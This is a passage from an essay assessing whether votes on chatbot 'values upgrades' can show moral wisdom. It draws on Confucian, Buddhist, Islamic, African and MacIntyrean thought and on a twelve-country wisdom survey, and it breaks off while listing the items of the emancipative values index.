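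On that reading, the dispute bears on transition stories. A follower of Mencius could easily believe that a character became wiser by paying attention to her own reactions, while a follower of Xunzi would ask who had taught her. But Mencius's sprouts are compassion, shame, respect and a sense of right and wrong, so he wasn't telling people to follow whatever excites them.

### Buddhist training and the authentic self

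In the *Discourse on the Characteristic of Not-Self*, which Buddhists regard as his second sermon, the Buddha considers everything a person might take to be the self: the body, feelings, perceptions, mental habits and consciousness. He argues that if any of them were really your self, you could tell it how to be, but you can't. All of them change, and clinging to what changes brings suffering, so none should be regarded as "mine" or "my self". A monk who sees this clearly stops clinging and becomes free.

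In Buddhism, seeing clearly takes training in conduct, concentration and wisdom. Someone who gives up lying, stealing and harming others has less to regret, which makes it easier to concentrate. With a steady mind, she can watch her feelings arise and pass without acting on them. Attachment to self weakens gradually. In the early texts, people lose the belief in a permanent self long before they lose the habit of thinking "I am".

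On a Buddhist view, discovering one's authentic self is a doubtful goal. A woman who looks inward will find moods, memories and impulses, and if she picks one as her real self, she has one more thing to defend. A meditation teacher might welcome the focus on bodily sensations in the card "Embodied Authenticity" but would question the assumption that they reveal an authentic self.

Some Buddhist teachings sound much closer to the authentic self. According to several Mahayana scriptures, every being has a buddha-nature, which greed and ignorance cover up as dirt covers gold. In the *Lankavatara Sutra*, a follower asks the Buddha how this differs from the eternal self that other religions teach. He replies that it is a way of explaining emptiness to people frightened by the idea of having no self. But in the 1980s, the Japanese scholars Hakamaya Noriaki and Matsumoto Shirō argued that buddha-nature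 isn't a Buddhist idea.

Buddha-nature gives little support to expressive individualism because it is the same in everyone. A person who discovers it hasn't learned what makes her unique.

Moral progress is also hard to recognize. In another early discourse, King Pasenadi tells the Buddha that some passing ascetics must be among the world's saints, though he later admits that they are his spies. The Buddha answers that a person's virtue can be known only by living with him for a long time, and only by someone attentive and wise.

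### Al-Ghazali on training the soul

The Quran mentions a soul that commands evil, a soul that blames itself and a soul at peace, which God calls back to himself. The three phrases come from different chapters. Later Muslim writers, especially Sufis (mystics), arranged them as stages. At first people obey their impulses, then their conscience troubles them, and finally they are content with God.

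The Persian theologian al-Ghazali (1058–1111) wrote in *On the Raising of Children* that a child's heart is a "precious uncut jewel" that will take any shape. He thought the first sign of understanding is shame, when a boy begins to see some things as ugly and avoids them. He advised parents to train the boy in eating, dress and speech, praise his good behavior in front of others, and usually pretend not to notice an occasional lapse. The boy should also learn to enjoy giving the best food to other people.

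The child will understand the reasons only as he approaches adulthood, for instance that the purpose of food is to give him strength to worship God. If his habits are good, such ideas will make a lasting impression, like an inscription on stone, but if he has grown used to boasting and greed, his heart will "shrink from accepting truth".

This seriously challenges any method that relies on votes. If bad habits make people unable to recognize a good reason, a majority with such habits could sincerely approve the wrong move. Al-Ghazali didn't trust people to judge even themselves. In the same book of his *Revival of the Religious Sciences*, he recommends learning about one's faults from a perceptive teacher, an honest friend or an enemy, or by noticing faults in others and looking for them in oneself.

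Muslims have long debated how far believers should follow authority (*taqlid*) and how far they should reason for themselves. Al-Ghazali was drawn to both. In his autobiography, *Deliverance from Error*, he recalls noticing that Christian children grew up to be Christians, Jewish children Jews and Muslim children Muslims, which made him want to know what he could believe on better grounds than his upbringing. He quotes a saying of the Prophet that every child is born with a sound nature, and that parents make him a Jew, a Christian or a Zoroastrian. He uses the same saying in his advice on raising children to show why parents should be careful.

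Even so, he thought few people should follow his example. At the end of his life he wrote a book urging scholars to keep ordinary believers away from theological speculation. The Egyptian reformer Muhammad Abduh (1849–1905) argued instead that Islam condemns blind imitation and calls on believers to use their reason. Suppose a woman stops relying on her teacher's rulings and starts studying the sources herself. Muslims could disagree about whether she became wiser without either side borrowing an idea from the West.

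### Menkiti, Gyekye and Metz on becoming a person

In "Person and Community in African Traditional Thought" (1984), Menkiti argues that a newborn is human but not yet fully a person. She becomes one by taking part in her community and meeting the obligations of her place in it. People can do this well or badly, and they can fail. Menkiti thinks it takes a long time, and quotes an Igbo proverb that an old man sitting down sees what a young man can't see standing up. Personhood can continue after death, as long as the living remember the ancestor by name. *The arc of personhood* compares this view with Kant's belief in the immortality of the soul and describes Menkiti's idea of the afterlife as the more social of the two.

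Other African thinkers also treat personhood as an achievement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Akan Philosophy of the Person*, Kenneth Kaunda, the former president of Zambia, praised Margaret Thatcher as "truly a person", meaning that she had earned a status people don't have automatically. He thus applied the standard to a British politician famous for her individualism.

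The Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye replied in 1992 that Menkiti had gone too far. In Gyekye's view, children are already persons because they have the capacity for reason and moral choice. Over a lifetime, people achieve good character or social standing rather than personhood. Communities shape their members, but members can criticize what they have inherited and reject some of it. *Communitarianism in African Thought* makes the related objection that Menkiti confuses being a person with being an impressive one.

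The disagreement matters most to someone whose community is wrong about her. If her neighbors decide how much of a person she is, a woman who refuses an unjust custom has no basis for contesting their judgment. On Gyekye's account, she was a person all along and may have seen something they missed.

Thaddeus Metz, an American-born philosopher who works in South Africa, argues in "Toward an African Moral Theory" (2007) that right actions promote harmony, which means sharing a way of life with others and caring about how their lives go. He places value in relationships rather than in the community's verdict, so a village that humiliates a woman to keep the peace isn't living in harmony with her, even if all her neighbors approve. To judge whether someone became wiser, Metz would presumably want to know what happened to that person's relationships, which a story with only one character may not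 mention.

### Discipline and curiosity again

Participants in the American trial approved of a move from discipline to curiosity. None of these thinkers judged that move, but several wrote about children and study, so we can make reasonable guesses about how they would have judged it.

Some would reverse that judgment. *Shall Children Play?* (Hsiung, 2022) describes how Zhu Xi (1130–1200), the most influential of the later Confucians, dismissed flying kites, kicking balls and keeping pets as useless. He didn't think children should be left to their own choices. From the fourteenth century, his commentaries were the standard texts for China's civil service examinations, which gave his views official weight. A parent who shared those views would expect a boy who followed his passions to stay at the computer.

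Wang Yangming (1472–1529), another Confucian, might accept much of the upgrade. He wrote to a friend that children delight in play and fear constraint, and that they wither like young plants when something blocks them. He complained about schools that resembled prisons and wanted pupils to sing, recite poetry and move about. This is close to the curiosity card, and it predates the United States. But he was trying to raise good people, and he kept ritual in the school day, partly because bowing was good exercise.

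In *The Pedagogical Philosophy of a Village Schoolteacher in Nineteenth-Century Sichuan*, Lidén (2023) translates passages by Liu Hengdian, a village teacher who thought severe beatings made bright pupils less bright and slow ones slower. Liu still thought unruly pupils needed flogging, but he wanted teachers to warn them first and to find a manner between sternness and slackness. A colleague of his, nicknamed the iron beater, hunted down exhausted boys who had gone to the toilet to sleep. According to Liu, many villagers praised this man as a good teacher and sent him their sons. A vote in that village might well have favored the iron beater's discipline, and Liu would have considered that a mistake.

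Confucius seems to have thought that interest comes first. In Moran's translation, *Lun Yu, the Analects of Confucius*, he says he never tries to open students up to learning unless they already feel "a pent up excitement" about it. His own story also begins when he sets his heart on learning. Discipline then sustains that interest through the middle of his life, and ease comes at the end. But he puts good conduct ahead of study, telling young men to be respectful, trustworthy and caring first, and to study the refinements of culture if they have energy left over.

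Al-Ghazali puts discipline first, but he also insists on play after school, because constant lessons "will cause his heart to die". He ends with the story of Sahl al-Tustari, an early Sufi, whose uncle taught him as a small boy to repeat silently that God was with him and watching him. He soon felt a sweetness in it. At thirteen he came across a difficult question and asked his family to send him to Basra. The scholars there couldn't answer it, so he traveled on until he found a man who could. Then he went home and fasted more strictly than before. His curiosity grew out of discipline and led him back to it, though he would seem to have left discipline behind if the story ended on the road to Basra.

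Buddhists would probably sympathize with the exhausted narrator of GPT-4's story. In one early discourse, a monk named Sona has trained so hard that he is ready to give up. The Buddha reminds him that his lute used to sound right only when the strings were neither too tight nor too loose, and advises him to balance his effort. Klingefjord and colleagues could call this a balancing value, because it explains what was wrong with Sona's discipline without replacing it.

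The Buddha valued curiosity about one's own mind and conduct. He taught his young son Rahula to examine each action before, during and after it and to ask whether it would harm anyone, which takes both discipline and curiosity. Hours spent happily studying the stars might have impressed him less. When a monk demanded to know whether the universe was eternal, the Buddha compared him to a man shot with a poisoned arrow who refuses treatment until he learns who shot him.

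The African philosophers would probably start with the people around the boy. Menkiti might approve of discipline that prepares him to meet his obligations and of curiosity that makes him useful to others, but would not consider personal growth enough on its own. Gyekye would give more weight to the boy's own talents. Metz might think that a parent who learned about the stars with her son had found something better than either card describes.

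The more modest claim, that parents who use only discipline are missing something, thus has supporters in several traditions. Support is much harder to find for the Meaning Alignment Institute's stronger claim that curiosity serves every purpose discipline served. A Daoist who admired the spontaneity of infants might come closest to agreeing, but even Wang wanted more structure than that.

### Sen on "Asian values"

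Concluding from all this that Americans prefer curiosity and Asians discipline would be the kind of generalization that the Indian economist and philosopher Amartya Sen warned against in "Human Rights and Asian Values" (1997). He was answering politicians, including Singapore's Lee Kuan Yew, who said that Asians valued order and discipline more than political freedom. Sen pointed out that Asia has about 60% of the world's population, and that no set of values is both shared by all Asians and distinct from those of everyone else.

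Sen also questioned the history. Confucius told a disciple to tell his ruler the truth even if it gave offense. The Indian emperor Ashoka promoted tolerance in the third century BCE, and the Mughal emperor Akbar did so while the Inquisition was persecuting heretics in Europe. In the West, Plato and Augustine cared a great deal about order. Sen accepted that Asian traditions contain authoritarian ideas, but he objected to treating those ideas as the essence of Asia and ignoring the rest.

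Western observers have made the same mistake. Confucius expects students who are shown one corner of a subject to find the other three themselves. Lidén notes that Arthur Smith, an American missionary of the 1890s, cited this as evidence that Chinese education asked too much of pupils. The philosopher Geir Sigurðsson cites it as evidence that Confucians wanted students to think critically.

Governments can also present a thinker who suits them as speaking for everyone. According to Made in China Journal's *The Trouble with Wang Yangming*, President Xi Jinping has called Wang's philosophy "the quintessence of China's traditional culture". Quoting Wang's views on play to show that the Chinese agree with Americans would be just as selective, since Zhu Xi had far more influence on the imperial examinations.

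People who reject part of a tradition often argue from its own sources. Abduh appealed to the Quran and Gyekye to Akan proverbs. In 1956 the Indian jurist B. R. Ambedkar led hundreds of thousands of people from the lowest castes into Buddhism, which he presented as a religion of social equality. He rejected the idea that people suffer in this life for what they did in a previous one. An outsider who told his followers that real Buddhists accept their social position would be taking one side in a dispute among Buddhists.

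The famous texts are also a narrow sample, because educated men wrote nearly all of them. Eno observes that the *Analects* seems to assume that only men matter in public life. Al-Ghazali tells boys not to cry when a teacher hits them, on the grounds that crying is for slaves and women, and we don't know how many mothers agreed with him.

A trial in Nigeria, China or the United Arab Emirates would need to report disagreement within each country as well as the average. Nigeria has large Muslim and Christian populations, so al-Ghazali's account may predict some Nigerians' votes better than Menkiti's. Most residents of the Emirates come from other countries. If readers in one country split between Zhu Xi's view of childhood and Wang's, a single national arrow would misrepresent many of them.

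### Less selfish, but toward whom?

The clearest agreement among the four traditions is that people improve when they become less self-centered and pay better attention to others. Mencius wanted the king to notice his subjects. Buddhists try to weaken the attachment behind selfishness, and al-Ghazali wanted children to enjoy giving. Menkiti thought people become persons largely by doing what they owe to others. The devout woman in the American trial told the chatbot that she had learned to "not just focus on myself", which all of them could recognize as growth.

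Americans would probably agree, but the trial provides little evidence of this, because none of the upgrades that Klingefjord and colleagues discuss in detail starts from a selfish value. That is a good reason to include upgrades that do in a trial abroad. If readers in every country approved of them, relativism would be harder to defend.

Values cards suit this part of morality well. In the *Analects*, Master Zeng examines himself every day on whether he has been loyal in planning for others, trustworthy with friends and faithful in practicing what his teacher taught him. His questions would read like a values card if they had a title. Many Americans would probably approve of loyalty and trustworthiness but wonder why practicing a teacher's lessons belongs on the same list.

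The agreement also weakens once someone has to choose between other people. A ruler once boasted to Confucius that one of his subjects was so upright that he reported his own father for stealing a sheep. Confucius replied that among his people, fathers and sons cover up for each other. If a transition story described a son who learns to put honesty ahead of family, American readers might see a gain in wisdom where Confucius would have seen a loss. Not every critic of individualism would side with him. Sands (2024) describes how Kwasi Wiredu, another Ghanaian philosopher, starts from personhood in community and arrives at impartiality and the Golden Rule.

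People disagree even more sharply about ritual. The disciple Zai Wo tells Confucius that one year of mourning for a parent should be enough, rather than three. He argues that customs decay when people neglect them for three years, and that nature renews itself in one. Confucius asks whether he would feel at ease eating good rice and wearing fine clothes after a year. Zai Wo says he would, and Confucius tells him to go ahead. After Zai Wo leaves, Confucius says that the disciple lacks humaneness, and points out that parents carry a child in their arms for three years.

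GPT-4 could turn Zai Wo's reasons into a convincing upgrade story in which the main character feels at peace and returns to work, and many readers would be happy for him. Confucius objected to Zai Wo feeling at ease so soon. Confucius cared about feeling as well as outward form, and said that real grief matters more in a funeral than attention to every detail. But he thought that a son's feelings could be wrong, and that the old practice might show what they ought to be.

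The traditions disagree about God and the self in ways that don't divide neatly into the West and everyone else. For al-Ghazali, good habits prepare people for God, so a card that keeps the habits but omits God leaves out their purpose. The Buddhist path doesn't need a creator, which a secular American might find easy to accept, but she might find the Buddhist view of the self stranger than al-Ghazali's.

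They also disagree about who is competent to judge. Participants in the American trial had equal votes on the stories they read. Menkiti would give more weight to age, and al-Ghazali to training. Xunzi would doubt that people could judge well before a teacher had changed what they wanted. None of the three could accept a majority's verdict as final without giving up part of his account of how people become wise.

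Some thinkers in these traditions defend personal choice, but few of them would consider it sufficient by itself. Gyekye defends people's right to criticize their community, and Abduh thought believers had to use their own reason. Both might welcome the attention to personal conscience in "Faith-anchored personal growth", the card that beat "Religious Adherence". Al-Ghazali would first ask what had shaped that conscience. Confucius trusted his own heart at seventy, but nothing in the *Analects* suggests he would have advised a fifteen-year-old to do the same.

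## MacIntyre on rival traditions and the example of Aquinas

Xunzi, al-Ghazali and Menkiti would have hesitated to let untrained people decide by majority who had become wiser. The Scottish-born philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre (1929–2025) offers a general explanation of why training might matter so much. He began as a Protestant and a Marxist, wrote as an atheist through the 1960s and most of the 1970s, and by 1984 was a follower of Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian. He wanted to know how such large changes of view can be reasonable when the people who make them often change their standards of reasoning too.

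### How one tradition can defeat another

MacIntyre developed his answer in an essay, *Epistemological Crises, Dramatic Narrative, and the Philosophy of Science* (1977), and a book, *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988). The argument has four steps:

1. People learn to reason within a tradition, which for MacIntyre is a long argument that a community carries on about what is true and good. They learn from their predecessors what counts as a good reason, and some of them later improve on it. He calls this tradition-constituted rationality.
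2. Nobody can stand outside all traditions to judge between them. Examples don't help, because people describe them in terms they have already learned. Hume thought reason could only serve the passions, while Aristotle thought it could direct them, and each could describe any human action in a way that fit his view.
3. People in a tradition sometimes run into problems that they can't solve by their own standards. MacIntyre calls this an *epistemological crisis*.
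4. People in a rival tradition may be able to solve those problems and explain why the first group got stuck. If the explanation is convincing by the first group's own standards, its members have good reason to admit defeat.

Individuals have such crises too. In one of MacIntyre's examples, a man believes that his employers and colleagues value him highly, and then he is suddenly fired. He needs to understand why he misread them, because until he does, he has little reason to trust his judgment of the people at his next job.

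According to *Narrative and the Rationality of Traditions* (Lutz, 2019), MacIntyre requires people who resolve a crisis within their tradition to solve the problem, explain why their earlier beliefs were open to that kind of failure, and show how the new account fits into the tradition's larger story.

MacIntyre also thought that anyone who has been through a crisis should expect to be wrong again. His model was Hamlet, whom he contrasted with Jane Austen's Emma. When Emma discovers that she has misjudged people, she simply replaces her error with what she now takes to be the truth. The narrator of GPT-4's story about discipline is like Emma, and never wonders whether curiosity might also disappoint.

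### Aristotle and Augustine in Paris

MacIntyre's main example comes from the University of Paris in the thirteenth century. Scholars there had inherited a Christian theology based largely on Augustine and were also reading newly translated works by Aristotle on nature, the mind and ethics. Augustine taught that sin had damaged human nature and that nobody could become truly good without God's grace. Aristotle thought that people with a good upbringing, in a good city, could become virtuous through practice.

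Some theologians wanted to limit Aristotle's influence, while some teachers of philosophy followed him even where he seemed to contradict Christian doctrine. Aquinas had studied both traditions thoroughly. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre*, this training let him see the strengths and weaknesses of each tradition from the standpoint of the other.

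Aristotle's followers had trouble explaining why people knowingly do wrong. Aristotle mostly blamed bad habits, or passions that cloud a person's knowledge. But Augustine recalled that as a boy he stole pears, though he had better ones at home, because he enjoyed doing something forbidden. He thought the will could turn away from a good that a person saw clearly, and Aristotle had no real equivalent.

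Their account of happiness also had a problem. Aristotle said that happiness must be complete and lack nothing, but he knew that bad luck can ruin anyone's life. He therefore called people happy only as humans can be, which seems to fall short of his own definition.

Augustine's followers had different difficulties. Their belief that the mind knows truth by God's light explained little about how someone gets from watching animals to a science of animals, which Aristotle had evidently produced. He also had a much more detailed account than they did of how people become courageous or fair through practice, and of how they reason from a goal to an action.

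Aquinas fitted Aristotle's account of learning, action and virtue into an Augustinian framework. He argued that Aristotle had defined happiness correctly but looked for it in this life, when only the vision of God after death could satisfy the definition. This solved Aristotle's problem and explained why he had to qualify his account of happiness. Augustine's idea of the will explained why people with good teachers still go wrong. Aquinas also showed Augustinians how pagans could acquire real virtues through practice, although those virtues couldn't bring them to God without grace.

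### Progress or conversion

MacIntyre considers this rational progress because people on both sides could see, by standards they already accepted, that Aquinas had solved some of their problems. Someone who merely converts adopts new beliefs and standards together, and may be unable to give old friends a reason for the change that they would accept.

The contrast is less clear-cut than that, though. According to First Things' *The Virtues of Alasdair MacIntyre*, MacIntyre ends the 1988 book by arguing that people who believe they must think for themselves need a transformation "amounting to a conversion" before they can understand that people become rational by taking part in a community's practices. Many of the American participants probably believe they must think for themselves, so argument alone may not be enough to get them started.

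The reception of Aquinas's work also poses a problem for MacIntyre. In 1277, three years after Aquinas died, church authorities at Paris and Oxford condemned a number of Aristotelian teachings, including some of his. As Lutz recounts, two of Aquinas's critics, Duns Scotus and William of Ockham, then framed the questions for later generations. MacIntyre sees this as a decline, but followers of Scotus would say that their teacher had corrected Aquinas's mistakes. Many theologians in Paris and Oxford didn't accept Aquinas's synthesis, though they were about as well qualified to judge it as anyone could be. MacIntyre's criteria are therefore more useful for describing a good argument between traditions than for producing agreement.

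### What a judge would have to know

To apply these criteria to the move from discipline to curiosity, we have to ask by whose standards discipline failed. GPT-4's narrator was exhausted and uninspired, which is a failure if the point of discipline is personal growth. But the Chinese mothers in Chao's study connected training with family harmony and what parents and children owe each other. They might see a tired, uninspired child as a reason to help him more, and would worry about discipline itself only if it made him dishonest or cold toward his parents.

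A judge who met MacIntyre's standard would need to:

- know the first tradition well enough to recognize what its own members consider a failure. MacIntyre compares this to learning a second first language, the way a child does, by living among people who speak it.
- know how members already deal with the problem. Christians have worried since the New Testament about people who keep the rules without love. An evangelical might agree that the "Religious Adherence" card has this weakness, but think that the remedy is repentance rather than personal growth.
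- know the rival tradition equally well, including its own unsolved problems.
- explain why the first tradition failed, in terms its members could accept.

Participants in the American trial had far less information to judge by. Some who judged religious stories were probably religious themselves, but two people can submit similar cards after learning very different things, one in a synagogue and the other in a Baptist church.

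MacIntyre criticizes the modern assumption that people can translate everything in another culture into their own language. The chatbot made such a translation when it wrote the devout participant's card, so even a reader who knew her tradition perfectly would have been judging the translation.

A vote by outsiders can show that a value appeals to people who don't already hold it, which is useful to know when building a chatbot that has to serve everyone. Outsiders may also notice a contradiction, or a victim, that members have stopped seeing. But they can't establish that the old value failed by its own standards or that the new one does everything the old one did. Polling 5,000 outsiders instead of 500 doesn't help, because the additional people also don't know what a practice like the Sabbath does for a community.

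The trial's 89% figure might come closer to what MacIntyre wants, but it is ambiguous. If it means that people whose values lost preferred the winning value to their own, and not just that they thought the outcome was fair, then those people were admitting a kind of defeat.

The devout participant may be better qualified than most of the voters. In describing how she changed her mind about abortion, she explains what was wrong with her earlier view and why she held it, and her account fits the rest of her faith. It meets MacIntyre's three requirements in outline, although her change led toward obedience. A woman who moved in the other direction might have an equally good account. MacIntyre would want the two of them to find out which could better explain the other's difficulties, which a vote on one short story can't establish.

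### Voting as part of a tradition

MacIntyre would probably also deny that the voting procedure is neutral. He argues that liberalism began as an attempt to escape tradition by appealing to principles that any rational person could accept. Liberals never agreed on those principles, he says, and their continuing argument became one more tradition, with its own idea of a good life. To someone who accepts this, giving everyone an equal vote and asking them to judge for themselves already favors the liberal tradition.

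Quinn (1991), in *MacIntyre, Whose Justice?*, thinks this goes too far. He points to John Rawls's hope that people with different religions and philosophies can support the same political institutions, each for their own reasons. The Jesuit John Courtney Murray, for example, defended the separation of church and state from within Catholic natural law.

Supporters of moral graph elicitation could similarly reply that a Catholic, a Confucian and an atheist could all accept a vote as a fair way to decide how a chatbot behaves. But each could accept the vote as fair without agreeing that the winning values are wiser. So the more supporters rely on Rawls's kind of agreement to defend the procedure, the less they can claim it has shown about wisdom.

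### The charge of relativism

Critics have often accused MacIntyre of relativism because he ties standards of reasoning to traditions. One answer is the Aquinas example, in which people could settle at least part of a dispute by standards they already had. MacIntyre also distinguishes truth from justification. People can justify their beliefs only by the standards available to them, but whether those beliefs are true depends on the world, and sometimes a whole tradition turns out to be wrong.

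MacIntyre admits that rival traditions can coexist for very long periods without settling their differences. Quinn doubts that the dispute between Aristotle's tradition and Kant's will end in the foreseeable future.

MacIntyre's other answer is a dilemma for the relativist who says that nobody can rationally decide between traditions. If she belongs to one of the rival traditions, and it isn't in crisis, she is already committed to its standards. If she belongs to no tradition, she has no standards for making a rational challenge.

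Quinn points out a third possibility, that someone might belong to a tradition that isn't a party to the dispute, such as natural science. A physicist could say that experiments can bring scientists to agree, and that moral traditions have nothing comparable.

Quinn is right that the dilemma fails, though the physicist's argument isn't decisive either. Mathematicians reach agreement without experiments, and Aquinas's argument about happiness relied on a gap in Aristotle's reasoning that a careful reader can find. The physicist has shown that agreement in ethics is harder to reach, which MacIntyre already accepts.

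Another common criticism is that MacIntyre's theory itself depends on the standards of his own tradition. *In defense of the rationality of traditions* (2015) argues that this criticism is mistaken. The criticism would in any case be more damaging if MacIntyre claimed to have a neutral proof, but he regards even Thomism as only the best account so far.

### Where one tradition ends and another begins

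MacIntyre's test works only if someone can say which tradition a value comes from. Peña (2019), in *Alasdair Agonistes*, compares this to biological classification, where species shade into one another and biologists have to decide where to draw the lines. Peña argues that the history of ideas is just as continuous, and that where people see breaks depends on their own outlook. MacIntyre distinguishes sharply between Hume and modern liberalism, but an Indian philosopher might see hardly any difference between them and notice divisions in Eastern thought that MacIntyre would miss.

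One possible reply draws on the theologian George Lindbeck, who compared religious doctrines to rules of grammar. Trenery (2014) uses his theory to explain what makes traditions distinct. Two Christians may disagree about nearly everything, but both will reject the claim that Jesus was merely a good teacher. Rules like this identify a tradition better than a list of opinions does, though people still argue about which rules are essential.

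Fuzzy borders are a serious problem for values cards, though they don't make all classification useless. "Inspiring Discipline" could come from a Confucian or Calvinist family, the army or a self-help book. "Religious Adherence" has a worse problem because it covers every religion. No community has spent centuries working out how to follow whatever religion one happens to have, so nobody could be an expert in the tradition behind that card. The closest match may be the liberal tradition of religious toleration.

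### Americans with more than one tradition

Modern Americans rarely belong to a single tradition. A participant might have Korean parents, attend a Methodist church, see a therapist and work for a company that emphasizes innovation. MacIntyre thinks such people have inherited fragments of different traditions. The philosopher Bernard Williams, reviewing the 1988 book in the London Review of Books, says MacIntyre pictures modern ideas of justice as ruins, and "not even the ruins of one building".

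If that is right, she may reason from duty one day and from self-fulfillment the next without noticing the conflict. Her vote on a transition story could depend on which vocabulary the story used, and a majority made up of such votes wouldn't represent any tradition's considered judgment.

She could also be unusually well placed to judge. A woman who has had to explain her parents and her therapist to each other may understand both better than someone who has known only one. Aquinas saw what he did because he was educated in two traditions, and MacIntyre grew up between a Gaelic culture of farmers, fishermen and storytellers and what he called "a culture of theories".

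The description that fits will vary from person to person, and the trial wasn't designed to find out which one fits whom. An interviewer could ask participants whether they had lived by both values, for how long, and what people who still live by the first value would say about the story.

### Taylor's shorter route

Charles Taylor agrees with MacIntyre that people can decide between two views without a neutral standard. He borrows MacIntyre's example of the Aristotelian physicists in Padua, who assumed that nothing moves without a mover and so couldn't explain why a cannonball keeps flying after it leaves the cannon. Galileo's physics removed the puzzle and explained why the Aristotelians had been unable to solve it.

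But Taylor thinks there is a more direct way to recognize a gain. In one of his examples, Joe isn't sure whether he loves Anne, because he also resents her and has vaguely assumed that people can't feel both. When he realizes they can, he knows he loves her. He knows he got from his old view to his new one by clearing up a confusion, so he doesn't have to test them against anything else.

This meets MacIntyre's demand fairly well when the person judging is the one who changed. Joe has held both views, and even his earlier self could follow the correction. It is less helpful between traditions. A secular friend might tell the devout participant that she has confused God's will with her church's opinions, and she might reply that her friend has confused conscience with desire. Each claims to have found the other's error, but they learned what counts as an error from different traditions. Taylor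 accepts that argument may be powerless between people from very different cultures.

A stranger judging a story has no evidence that the narrator was confused about discipline except GPT-4's description. Taylor allows outsiders to propose that someone is confused, as a social worker might with Pete, the resentful eldest son, but the proposal works only if Pete comes to recognize the confusion as his own. The closest equivalent for a moral graph would be to show each story to people who live by the value the character left behind and ask whether it describes a mistake they recognize.

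## A twelve-country study of wisdom and what a fair test of upgrades would require

No published trial has tested transition stories outside the United States, so the closest substitute is a survey about wise people. In *Dimensions of wisdom perception across twelve countries on five continents*, Rudnev, Barrett and colleagues (2024) asked roughly 2,700 people to compare characters such as a scientist, a politician and a 12-year-old, and then to rate how wise each one was.

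### Who seems wise

The researchers used 16 convenience samples, made up of people they could easily reach rather than people chosen to represent whole countries. All participants in the Americas were university students. The samples in India and South Africa included speakers of Meitei, Zulu and Sepedi. The paper's title refers to twelve countries, but the University of Waterloo's *People seen as wise share these characteristics, according to a new study* lists eleven.

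Participants judged ten people: a scientist, a doctor, a teacher, a fair person, a politician, a religious person, people aged 75, 45 and 12, and themselves. Each participant compared one of the ten with the other nine. For each pair, they imagined both people facing a difficult choice with no clear right or wrong answer, and said which was more likely to show each of 19 characteristics, such as thinking logically, caring for others' feelings and controlling their emotions. That made up to 171 comparisons per participant.

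Rudnev and colleagues then used factor analysis, which groups items that people answer in similar ways, and found two dimensions. *Reflective orientation* covers thinking before acting, thinking logically, thinking in many ways, controlling emotions, and applying knowledge and experience. *Socio-emotional awareness* covers caring for others' feelings, noticing one's own emotions, considering other perspectives, and recognizing that one might be wrong.

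People who seemed more reflective also seemed wiser, with a correlation of 0.47. The correlation for socio-emotional awareness was only 0.23, and even that may overstate its importance, because people rated high on one dimension were usually rated high on the other. When Rudnev and colleagues held reflectiveness constant, people who seemed more socio-emotionally aware seemed slightly less wise, except among the most reflective. For example, participants rated the teacher about as reflective as the scientist and more socio-emotionally aware, but they rated the scientist wiser.

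Rudnev and colleagues had expected cultures to differ more than they did. They grouped the samples into eight regions and found the same two dimensions in all of them. Participants in different regions also mostly agreed about where the ten people stood on each dimension. The average correlation between regions was 0.97 for reflective orientation and 0.81 for socio-emotional awareness, so participants agreed more about who thinks carefully than about who is sensitive to others.

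This counts against the idea that every society has its own unrelated concept of wisdom. The preference for explicit reasoning that worries conservatives might be widespread rather than specifically American. If people in Morocco, China and Slovakia all associate wisdom with thinking logically, readers in all three might favor a story in which someone thinks a habit through and drops it.

However, participants judged people, not changes in values. Nearly all the characteristics describe how someone approaches a choice and have little to do with what that person cares about. Al-Ghazali and John Rawls were both reflective, but a reader who admires that in both could still think that someone who switched from one man's values to the other's had become more foolish.

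The characteristic closest to those disagreements was paying attention to what nature or divinity is telling you, and it was one of three whose meaning varied by region. Participants in the Meitei, Zulu and Sepedi samples stood out in how they connected this characteristic with socio-emotional awareness. Rudnev and colleagues tentatively suggest that more traditional communities emphasize nature and divinity more.

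Rudnev and colleagues also left three characteristics out of the main analysis. One was "disengage from the situation and let it unfold", which had little connection with either dimension, though a Daoist might have ranked it among the most important. The results were much the same with all 19 characteristics. Even so, the researchers claim only that there are at least two dimensions, and they acknowledge that adding behavior such as praying might reveal others.

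### Does the question mean the same thing everywhere?

The claim that meanings varied by region comes from a test of measurement invariance. The usual test starts from an equation for a person's answer to one item:

x = τ + λξ + ε

Here x is the answer and ξ is the underlying trait, such as how reflective the doctor seems to this person. The loading, λ, is how much the answer rises when the trait rises by one unit. The intercept, τ, is the answer we would expect if the trait were at zero, and ε is everything else that affects the answer. The loading and the intercept can differ between groups. *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy* describes three levels of invariance, each stricter than the one before:

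- *Configural invariance* requires the same items to go with the same traits in every group.
- *Metric invariance* also requires each item to have the same loading in every group. Researchers can then compare how strongly a trait is related to other things, such as rated wisdom.
- *Scalar invariance* also requires the same intercepts. Only then can researchers safely compare groups' averages.

Suppose people in two countries find the doctor equally reflective, but in one country politeness adds half a point to every rating. The average ratings will differ by half a point even though opinions are the same. Scalar invariance fails because the intercepts differ.

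Rudnev and colleagues judged each level by how well the equations fit the data, using an index on which anything above 0.9 is acceptable. The configural version scored 0.922. Requiring equal loadings for every item lowered the score to 0.901, a drop of 0.021, which is about twice what a common rule of thumb allows. When they let the loadings of three items vary by region, the score was 0.912, a drop of 0.010, which is just within the limit. Researchers call this partial metric invariance.

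They allowed three items to vary between countries: the one about nature or divinity, awareness of bodily expressions, and considering someone else's perspective. Chinese participants treated considering another perspective as a sign of socio-emotional awareness, while Indian participants connected it with being reflective. The other 13 items in the main analysis worked similarly enough in every country, and researchers often accept a comparison if at least half the items do.

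Rudnev and colleagues could not test scalar invariance because every answer compared two people, which fixed the relevant intercepts at zero. This is a reasonable tradeoff, since direct comparison also removes the effect of any tendency to give everyone high marks.

Participants in the American trial answered yes, no or not sure, so a foreign trial in the same format would have no such protection. If 60% of readers in Lagos approved a move that 75% of Americans approved, the difference might reflect their ideas of wisdom. But the Americans might also be more willing to say yes to a stranger's story, or the local word for "wiser" might suggest caution or education. Baumard and Sperber's warning about misreading cultural differences applies here.

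### The dispute over emancipative values

Political scientists have argued for a decade about how much such problems matter. The argument concerns an index of *emancipative values* that Christian Welzel built from the World Values Survey, which has covered about 100 countries. Sokolov (2018), in *The Index of Emancipative Values*, lists its twelve items, which form four groups:

- autonomy: whether children should learn independence and imagination, and whether the person leaves obedience off the list
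- choice: how acceptable divorce, abortion and homosexuality are
- equality: whether men should come first in education, jobs and politics
- voice: how much priority free speech and a say in decisions should have

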